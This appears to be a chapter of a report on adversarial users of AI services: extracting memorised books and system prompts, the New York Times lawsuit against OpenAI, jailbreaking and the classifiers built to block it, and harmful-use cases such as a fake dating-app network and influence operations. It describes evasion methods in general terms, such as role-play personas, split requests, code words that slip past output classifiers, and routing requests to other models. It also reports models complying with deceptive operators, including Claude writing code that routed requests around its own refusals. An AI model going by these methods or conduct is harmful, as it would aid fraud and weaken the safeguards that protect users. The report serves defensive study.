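where m is the number of matching words left and |B| is the length of the book in words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, GPT-4.1 produced about 3,200 matching words, or 4 percent of the book. The table gives the best run on that book for each model. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

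| Model | Altered requests before one worked | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 was the most resistant model. Extraction took the most attempts to start, and the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, though it sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the model. They also warn against ranking the four models by these figures, because they used different settings for each.

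*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised by Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, but most runs still recovered 10 percent or less of the book. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them out of copyright. The opening step failed on every model for one romance novel and for a novel published after all four models had finished training. The failure on the later novel is good evidence that the method detects memorised text and not clever guessing.

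None of the four models is a current flagship, and the results give little evidence of how well the procedure would work on their successors. The team told the providers about the procedure in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. It still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

Later work suggests that a model's refusals are easy to remove and that the memorized text remains underneath. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full prose. The models then reproduced passages from books by authors other than those used in the fine-tuning, although the requests contained only plot descriptions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, adds that a model can sometimes produce a close copy of a work that nobody can extract word for word. A provider that blocks only exact matches would miss such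 close copies.

### System prompts

The best-known leak of a system prompt came in February 2023, days after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its instructions, which included its internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

The confirmation mattered because extracted system prompts are hard to verify. A researcher who extracts a page of *Harry Potter* can check it against the book, but a user who extracts a system prompt usually has nothing to compare it with, and the text may be a hallucination. Getting the same text repeatedly from separate accounts is decent evidence that it's real.

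Providers disagree about whether system prompts need protection. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, so a user who extracts one of those gets text that is already public. In its 2025 list of risks, OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security, and to keep passwords and keys out of it. The reasoning is that the prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, so a persistent user will probably extract it.

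Companies have reasons to keep their prompts private. A start-up's product may be little more than a well-known model with a carefully written prompt, so a rival who obtained the prompt could quickly copy the product. A prompt that lists forbidden topics also shows a jailbreaker which rules to work around. Whether extracting a prompt harms anyone therefore depends on the operator, and a provider that hosts thousands of applications may not know which operators object.

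### What an extractor looks like in the logs

Users extracting data tend to send many near-identical requests, often asking the model to continue or repeat something. In the sample rows from Lee's simulated log, the data-extraction session has 23 requests, sent through the API at a steady pace of about one every 13 seconds. Its questions vary less in structure than those in any other row, including the denial-of-service flood. This is only one invented session, and Lee's detector performs poorly on data-extraction sessions overall.

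The book experiments give a more realistic idea of request volume. For the four books whose figures Ahmed and colleagues list, a run took between 4 and 1,000 requests for the model to continue the text, far fewer than Alibaba's nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Searching for a version of the request that gets past a refusal is more conspicuous, because it can involve sending thousands of garbled copies of one sentence in a row.

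A novelist who pastes in a draft and keeps asking for the next scene looks much like someone extracting a novel. A company checking whether a model it fine-tuned leaks customer records also looks much like someone extracting data. For published text, the output is a better sign of extraction than the requests, because a provider can compare answers with known works as the model writes them. Google does something like this. In the researchers' early runs, Gemini stopped returning text and cited a policy on reciting copyrighted material, until they found a way around the check. Comparing outputs with known works would also catch the method in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, where the requests contain nothing from the book.

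### Who extracts data

Almost all the public evidence comes from researchers and from people suing AI companies, and there are few confirmed criminal cases. The research is also limited. Iyer and colleagues found attacks that disclose information in 55 of the papers they reviewed, and jailbreaking in 712. Criminals don't publish their results, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that they rarely extract data. But those who want personal data can instead buy whole stolen databases, which are better organised than chatbot output.

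Litigants have a stronger motive, because extracting their own book from a model could help authors win a copyright case. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two American lawsuits over AI training decided by the time they wrote, both judges remarked that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of a model reproducing their works. A German court has found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling is under appeal.

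### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles without permission. Its complaint included 100 examples of output it had extracted that closely matched its reporting, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the suit, alleging that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

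OpenAI said in its filing that the New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to retrieve its articles, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. OpenAI also complained that the Times had fed in portions of the articles it was trying to retrieve, according to the filing as quoted in Newser's *OpenAI Claims NYT Paid Someone to Hack It*. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, replied that the newspaper was simply using the products to look for evidence of copying. Carrier Management (2024) reported that OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law.

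Giving a model the start of a passage is the standard test for memorisation, and the opening of an article can't supply the wording of the rest, so the complaint about feeding in articles is weaker than it sounds. The number of attempts suggests that ordinary readers rarely get Times articles this way, which matters if the Times argues that ChatGPT replaces a subscription, but it doesn't show that the articles are absent from the model.

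OpenAI's expert checked 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarises the company's brief of October 2026. If each case came from a separate conversation, that is about one conversation in 830,000. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts measured similarly low rates. In July, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for withholding data sets and chat logs. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports the request, along with OpenAI's denial and its argument that it was protecting users' privacy.

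The case now combines about a dozen suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI that month. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. No ruling had appeared by early December.

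The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, argues that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The distinction also matters for classification, because text that a chatbot looks up and copies is not evidence of what the model memorized. A copied answer can look identical to a memorized one, and the provider would have to check the log for a web search to tell them apart.

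Judged by its target, the Times's activity was data extraction, because the Times wanted particular text and kept trying until the model produced it. The Times already owned the text, so it gained only proof that the model could reproduce it. "Hacking" is a poor description, since by OpenAI's own account the Times used only prompts.

Whether the Times was an adversarial user depends on how much weight the provider's rules deserve. If OpenAI is right about its terms, the Times broke them deliberately and against OpenAI's interests, which meets the usual definition. Relying on that definition alone seems wrong, because a company could then make anyone who checks its conduct an adversary by forbidding the check. It would be fairer to label the case data extraction and note that the user was testing for its own property. Under Lee's scheme, the case would go to the lawyers, who should handle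 it. An automatic ban would be a mistake because it would cut off a legal opponent's access to evidence.

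## Jailbreaking

A jailbreak is input crafted to make a model do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The safeguard may be the model's training, an operator's system prompt, or a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. The researchers who tried thousands of wordings to get a model to start reciting *Harry Potter* were jailbreaking it, as were the competitors who got Claude to print its hidden reasoning.

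### Requests that resemble jailbreaks

Openly asking a model for something forbidden isn't jailbreaking, even if the model answers. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models of the time 390 questions that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Without any jailbreak, five models answered 41 to 60 percent of the questions on average, and the sixth answered 86 percent.

Honest requests become harder to distinguish from jailbreaks when a model wrongly refuses them, because most people respond to a refusal by rephrasing. A nurse who is refused an answer about a lethal dose and then mentions working at a hospital has reworded a request to get past a safeguard. Providers cause some of these refusals on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block so that fewer dangerous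 ones slip through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. A direct injection aimed at a safety restriction is a jailbreak. A direct injection that gets a shop's chatbot to give a discount is a jailbreak only if the shop had instructed the chatbot to refuse.

A case from June 2026 shows how much the definition depends on intent. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kahn's *‘Fix this code’* (2026) reports that the request was three words long. The US government imposed export controls three days after the model's release. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until July 1. A developer could type the same three words without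 suspecting that a safeguard existed, and Anthropic lists fixing simple vulnerabilities as a use it intends to allow. If the researchers were jailbreaking and the developer isn't, only their intent differs.

Some users try to jailbreak a model by asking it to play a fictional character who has no rules. Others claim that the model is in a special mode, or that they have an authority they don't have. Some work up to the forbidden request over many turns. Others split it into harmless-looking pieces, or ask for the answer in disguised language. Automated tools try altered wordings until one works.

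### The hobbyists of 2022 and 2023

The best account of why people jailbreak models is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). It draws on interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with those who posted most about breaking models and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist, and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

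Most participants attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about what the models might do if nobody probed them in public, and some wanted online attention or a job. One had challenged friends and family to get forbidden answers out of a model. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and few kept organised records. They had no settled name for the activity, which six people called prompt engineering and only two called jailbreaking.

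Inie and colleagues define the activity as non-malicious, but their method made that result likely. They looked for people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. The study is good evidence about jailbreakers who share their work, but it provides little evidence about how many others there were.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. These came from 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 79 percent shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days.

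The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. These small clusters typically involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days, so most of the spread came from a few templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded templates and voted on whether they worked. A newcomer with no skill could copy the template with the most votes.

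Public sharing helps providers too, because their staff can read the same websites. Shen and colleagues found that some Discord users asked others not to repost prompts, to avoid detection. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts the researchers tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48 to 86 percent, so OpenAI had apparently blocked particular wordings more than the underlying tricks.

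### Who jailbreaks now

By 2026, some jailbreakers could earn tens of thousands of dollars for a single technique. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden questions (Anthropic, 2026, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). Applicants go through a selection process, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and test against a set list of dangerous biological questions. OpenAI has doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 to $50,000. In October, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

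Much of what amused the early hobbyists earns no bounty. OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, which it reserves for occasional private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* gives two examples of jailbreaks that don't qualify: making a model use rude language and getting it to return information anyone could find with a search engine.

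Independent jailbreakers still publish their results, and providers dispute them. In June 2026 one researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

Criminals also jailbreak models, sometimes by posing as paid testers. According to Lee, the person who used Claude to break into Mexican government systems between December 2025 and February 2026 told it that the work was part of a bug bounty programme. The known jailbreakers of 2026 include bounty hunters, company researchers, hobbyists, criminals and rival developers, but there are no public figures on how common each is. Bounty hunters are probably over-represented in this evidence because the companies that pay them publicise the results.

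### What a jailbreaker looks like in the logs

People who jailbreak by hand send far fewer requests than a distiller's program can. In Anthropic's most recent published trial, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. At that rate, a tester would send a few hundred requests in an afternoon, so the slow pace of Lee's simulated jailbreak session seems realistic.

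Changes in the requests are a more telling sign. *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu and Guo, 2026) describes a session that opens with harmless requests, moves on to probing and rewording, and becomes plainly dangerous only near the end. The paper's detector therefore tracks retries, refusals and drift in meaning from turn to turn. In simulations, a group of features that track risk across turns did almost as well alone as the full detector. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaking, because the simulated attacks targeted AI agents, for example by getting them to read a private file and then email it out.

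After a run of refusals, a jailbreaker either gives up or finds wording that works, and may then share it. Someone who pastes in a working template gets an answer on the first try, so the session contains no refusals or escalation for the provider to notice. The provider can still detect the template itself. Jailbreak prompts in the 2023 collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and the same long opening from many unrelated accounts is hard to explain innocently. The provider can therefore catch the inventor of a jailbreak by behaviour within a session, but needs to compare accounts to catch the people who borrow it.

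Honest users do some of the same things as jailbreakers. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game or story. A novelist who keeps getting refusals when writing a villain will reword the request, escalate and perhaps give up, much as a jailbreaker does.

### How constitutional classifiers work

Behaviour often reveals a jailbreaker too late, so providers also check the content of each exchange as it happens. Anthropic's first version of this defence, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons.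 According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent, but needed 23.7 percent more compute and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

Testers got around the classifiers by scattering pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. These attacks also make the model less accurate. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one such attack and 32 percent under another, so answers obtained this way may well be wrong.

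*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's replacement for its earlier pair of classifiers. The main change is that a single "exchange classifier" now reads the answer together with the request, which makes code words easier to spot. Running it on everything would take 50 percent more compute than the old pair, so a check that uses much less compute runs first.

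That check is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers, its activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. It adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token on one open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

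The probe screens all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, which happened in about 5.5 percent of cases, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and blocks the answer if the combined score is too high. Honest users aren't interrupted when their exchanges go to the second stage, so the probe's threshold can be low. Anthropic reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

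Outside research supports the idea that jailbreaks show up in a model's activations. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found distinct patterns for jailbreak prompts in several open models. They then took a version of Llama without its safety training and had it skip the layers where the pattern was strongest. This blocked 78 percent of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94 percent of harmless prompts. Disrupting the other 6 percent would be far too much for a commercial service.

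### Test results and remaining weaknesses

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives the results, with compute measured relative to a rebuilt copy of the first version.

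| Version | Relative compute | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence that the last version is the hardest to break is thin. With one more flaw, that version would have had a higher rate than either of the two before it. The three newer versions together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the old version. This is better evidence that reading both sides of the exchange helps.

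Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent of requests to 0.05 percent, or one in every 2,000. The rebuilt first version refused only 0.073 percent, so most of that drop seems to have come from something other than the new design, perhaps from where Anthropic set the threshold.

No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final version, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even against the rebuilt first version, testers needed an average of 27 hours for each of the four universal jailbreaks they found. That would deter a hobbyist, but probably not a well-funded group. The tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how well a provider can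 block requests for scam messages.

Fable 5 has separate classifiers for cyberattacks, which have been harder to evaluate. 0DIN, a company that runs a jailbreak bounty platform, tried its collection of known techniques on successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it, but the decline is still large, and it is contrary to 0DIN's commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks remain common.

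Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, because counting them gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one. The scale scores how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. The Amazon technique would probably have scored at or near zero on that measure, because in Anthropic's tests several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic wrote the scale after that incident and benefits from a low score, but outsiders can repeat the comparison with weaker models.

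Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

### Three people who send the same prompt

People with different intentions can attempt the same jailbreak, and a classifier that receives only the exchange has to give them the same score. For example, three people might paste the same template into a chatbot, followed by the same request for a message that appears to come from a bank. One is a hobbyist who wants to see whether the template still works, another is under contract to the provider to test its fraud safeguards, and the third is a fraudster who plans to send the message to pensioners.

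The provider can identify the tester in advance. Anthropic gives its accepted bounty hunters a separate model name for authorised testing and ties their accounts to an address from HackerOne, the company that runs the programme. If a tester uses a personal account, the provider cannot identify them this way. Authorisation is also limited in scope, so a tester accepted for biological questions would have no permission to ask for a fake bank message. Claiming to be a tester in the chat does not prove authorisation, since the fraudster can make the same claim, as the Mexican attacker did.

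The provider mostly has to wait and see what the user does next to tell the hobbyist from the fraudster. The hobbyist has what they wanted once the model answers, and may take a screenshot and leave. The fraudster may ask for a more convincing version of the message, then for versions that name other banks or use other languages. But one good message could be enough for a fraud, so a session that ends after the first answer could belong to either.

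Lee's jailbreak label fits both the hobbyist and the fraudster, although only the fraudster means to hurt anybody. It also fits the tester's method, but the tester has the provider's permission and so isn't an adversarial user. In its rules for security work, Anthropic separates legitimate from harmful use by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It already applies this test to some customers by manually vetting them and letting them use models without these classifiers, so a prompt blocked on one account can get an answer on another.

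## Harmful use

A harmful user wants a model's output in order to injure, defraud, deceive or secretly watch other people. Users belong to this class because of what they want the output for, whether or not they got past a safeguard. A fraudster who jailbreaks a model to get a fake bank message fits two of Lee's classes, but one who simply asks for a polite reminder to update account details, and gets it, fits only harmful use. Lee's one-line description of the class is too narrow for many of the cases providers now report. An intrusion that a model carries out with its own tools counts as agentic misuse instead.

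Providers often miss harmful use because the individual requests are harmless. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor who built spyware and fake login pages by dividing the work into tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the actor spread the tasks over smaller sessions. This case and many of those below come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are a poor guide to everyday fraud.

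### The dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play most of the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most seven a day for each customer.

The apps made money by selling coins, which customers used to top up a limited allowance of messages and matches. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. These workers did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing on live video to convince a customer that the app was genuine. When they wrote messages, another company's model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio's software also generated fake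 likes and visitors, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Little of this was apparent from the conversations. The studio's system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The prompt told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. These instructions look damning to anyone who knows about the apps, but the operator of an honest companion app may also want its characters to stay in character, and its customers know they are talking to software. The studio lied in its advertising, which Claude did not receive.

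In a few of the sampled exchanges, including some in which a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. A monitor that read the reasoning could have passed those exchanges to a human reviewer.

Smaller romance frauds work in a similar way. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* describes a network that used chatbots to promote a fake dating service to young men in Indonesia. In another case, people posing as lawyers charged upfront fees for recovery services that didn't exist.

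### Five biology cases

Anthropic's five biology cases are harder to classify, because Anthropic doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm. Their work was dual-use, meaning it could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military institute. Their request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised its users' locations by sending traffic through the United States, and hid the content by using a service that keeps no data. When Claude was likely to refuse a request,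 the platform could send it to a competitor's model.

The classifier had blocked every exchange about the original application. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the ban barely interrupted the platform. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The new version sent sensitive biology requests straight to more permissive models, and its pre-release test failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing and testing, because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit material from the research project, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function.

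In the second case, a researcher in an unsupported country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments, analyse data and write up results. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

The classifiers let the other three cases through, largely by design. One customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The application was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two researchers were redesigning toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic built its biology classifier to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it does not target experts studying new molecules.

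One of those two researchers told Claude to be vague in progress reports about the identity of some of the agents. That is a reason for suspicion, but scientists also keep secrets for commercial reasons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries, which it could establish without determining what the work was for. It could not have banned a researcher doing the same work in Boston on those grounds.

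The five are suspected cases of harmful use that a specialist needs to examine. None clearly meets the definition, since a scientist who wants a vaccine or a painkiller doesn't want to injure anyone, and most will probably turn out to be innocent. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

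### Influence operations and their audiences

An influence operation is an attempt to shape what people believe while hiding who is behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one from Russia and another from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. They recruited local people who apparently did the research in good faith, without knowing whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

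The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and creating fakes was a small part of their use, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they described impersonating an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A local news outlet confirmed that at least one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

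The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen real outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which did much worse. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many from the operation's own accounts. The operators' internal reports inflated the results with a misleading calculation.

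OpenAI and Anthropic both rate such operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category 1, the material stays within one community on one platform, and in higher categories it has spread further. The table compares the two operations with four that Anthropic found.

| Operation | Main way it reached people | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Deceived schools, forged leaks, news coverage | 5 | OpenAI |
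| Iranian fake journalists, articles | About a dozen real outlets | 4 | OpenAI |
| Iranian fake journalists, comments | Social media | 2 | OpenAI |
| Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic | Daily FM radio, Telegram, local news | 4 | Anthropic |
| Emirati campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and matching accounts on X | 2 | Anthropic |
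| Kenyan political posts | Fake accounts on one platform | 1 | Anthropic |

The operations that reached the most people used somebody else's audience, such as a radio station's listeners or a magazine's readers. Producing a lot of text did not reach as many. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with them. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI traced to a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, also seems to have reached only small audiences, although it was elaborate.

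None of the operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 rated above Category 2, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russian operation is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category 5. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because the operators got their widest reach by impersonating an official body, which doesn't require a language model. Anthropic stopped several low-rated operations before they had time to build an audience, so some of them might otherwise have spread further. The scale also measures exposure, and people who read a false story don't necessarily believe it.

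### Services for criminals and other clients

Criminals can buy services that write prompts for them. *Malla* (2024), by Lin, Cui and colleagues, was the first systematic study of these services and examined 212 of them. Some gave customers access to an uncensored model, while others passed requests to a commercial model along with a jailbreak prompt. The team identified eight underlying models and collected 182 prompts designed to get past the safeguards of public models.

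Recent reports describe individual services and don't give a comparable count. The newer services are more specialised than a chatbot without rules. Anthropic mentions a Telegram bot from 2025 that wrote dating messages for scammers. It also found that a member of a data-theft group was using Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

Some sellers are registered companies that also do lawful business. The French advertising agency wrote for different political sides, apparently depending on who paid. A commercial surveillance vendor gave Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and had it estimate each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. Anthropic banned the vendor's account in June 2026, while the product was still a pilot.

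In these cases, the provider's customer is the seller, and the person who uses the output to do harm may never open an account. A sudden change of political opinion is normal for an agency that takes on a new client, though it would be odd in an individual activist.

### Traffic, text and paperwork

Traffic from harmful users is often unremarkable. A person who needs one forged letter sends a few requests at human speed from an ordinary account. A Kenyan operator ordered political posts over several sessions in batches of exactly 50, and used the same method to advertise shops. A small Russian team developing attack drones had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

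The dating network is the obvious exception, since 2.36 million messages in two weeks averages about two a second, but a successful companion app could produce the same traffic. Many of the users in these cases also hid their location with a VPN. Detecting VPN use helps a provider enforce bans on users from certain countries, but many honest people use VPNs too.

The instructions users give a model can help identify harmful use. Several operators in Anthropic's cases told Claude to remove signs of machine writing, and some also had it conceal that their material came from a state. One operator working for Russian state media told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified and to present those claims as confirmed. An Emirati campaign loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions. An editor may have good reasons to ask for more natural prose, but few honest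 editors would ask a model to misstate where a text came from.

Operators also revealed what they were doing in their office work. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request quotes, find suppliers and draft tender documents, which all looked mundane. The manager then used Claude to help write briefings that openly described the purchases to a director as a way around European trade controls. The Russians in Latin America recorded their deceptions in memos to their superiors. KJZZ quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, as saying that their use of AI as a shortcut helped get them caught.

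Such memos can also mislead investigators. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. A provider that accepted every claim in these memos would overestimate what the operation had achieved.

A provider that has agreed to keep no data lacks the text it would need to detect harmful use. A provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The dating studio likewise used different models for conversation, suggested replies and pictures.

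Sometimes the missing context comes from outside. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Public posts can also supply context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, linked to the Russian network Rybar, that wrote batches of short comments. Other accounts, which appeared to belong to people in different parts of the world, then posted them, so readers saw many commentators even though OpenAI's records showed one cluster of users.

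### The difficulty of inferring intent

Harmful use does not always involve trying to get past a safeguard. A thief who wants to trick a company's help desk into resetting a password can ask which stories callers use to do this, and a security teacher can send an identical request in order to train staff to recognise those stories. Any harm happens later, in a phone call that the provider knows nothing about. Follow-up requests are weak evidence of who is asking, since a teacher might want a realistic script and a thief can ask for a quiz as cover.

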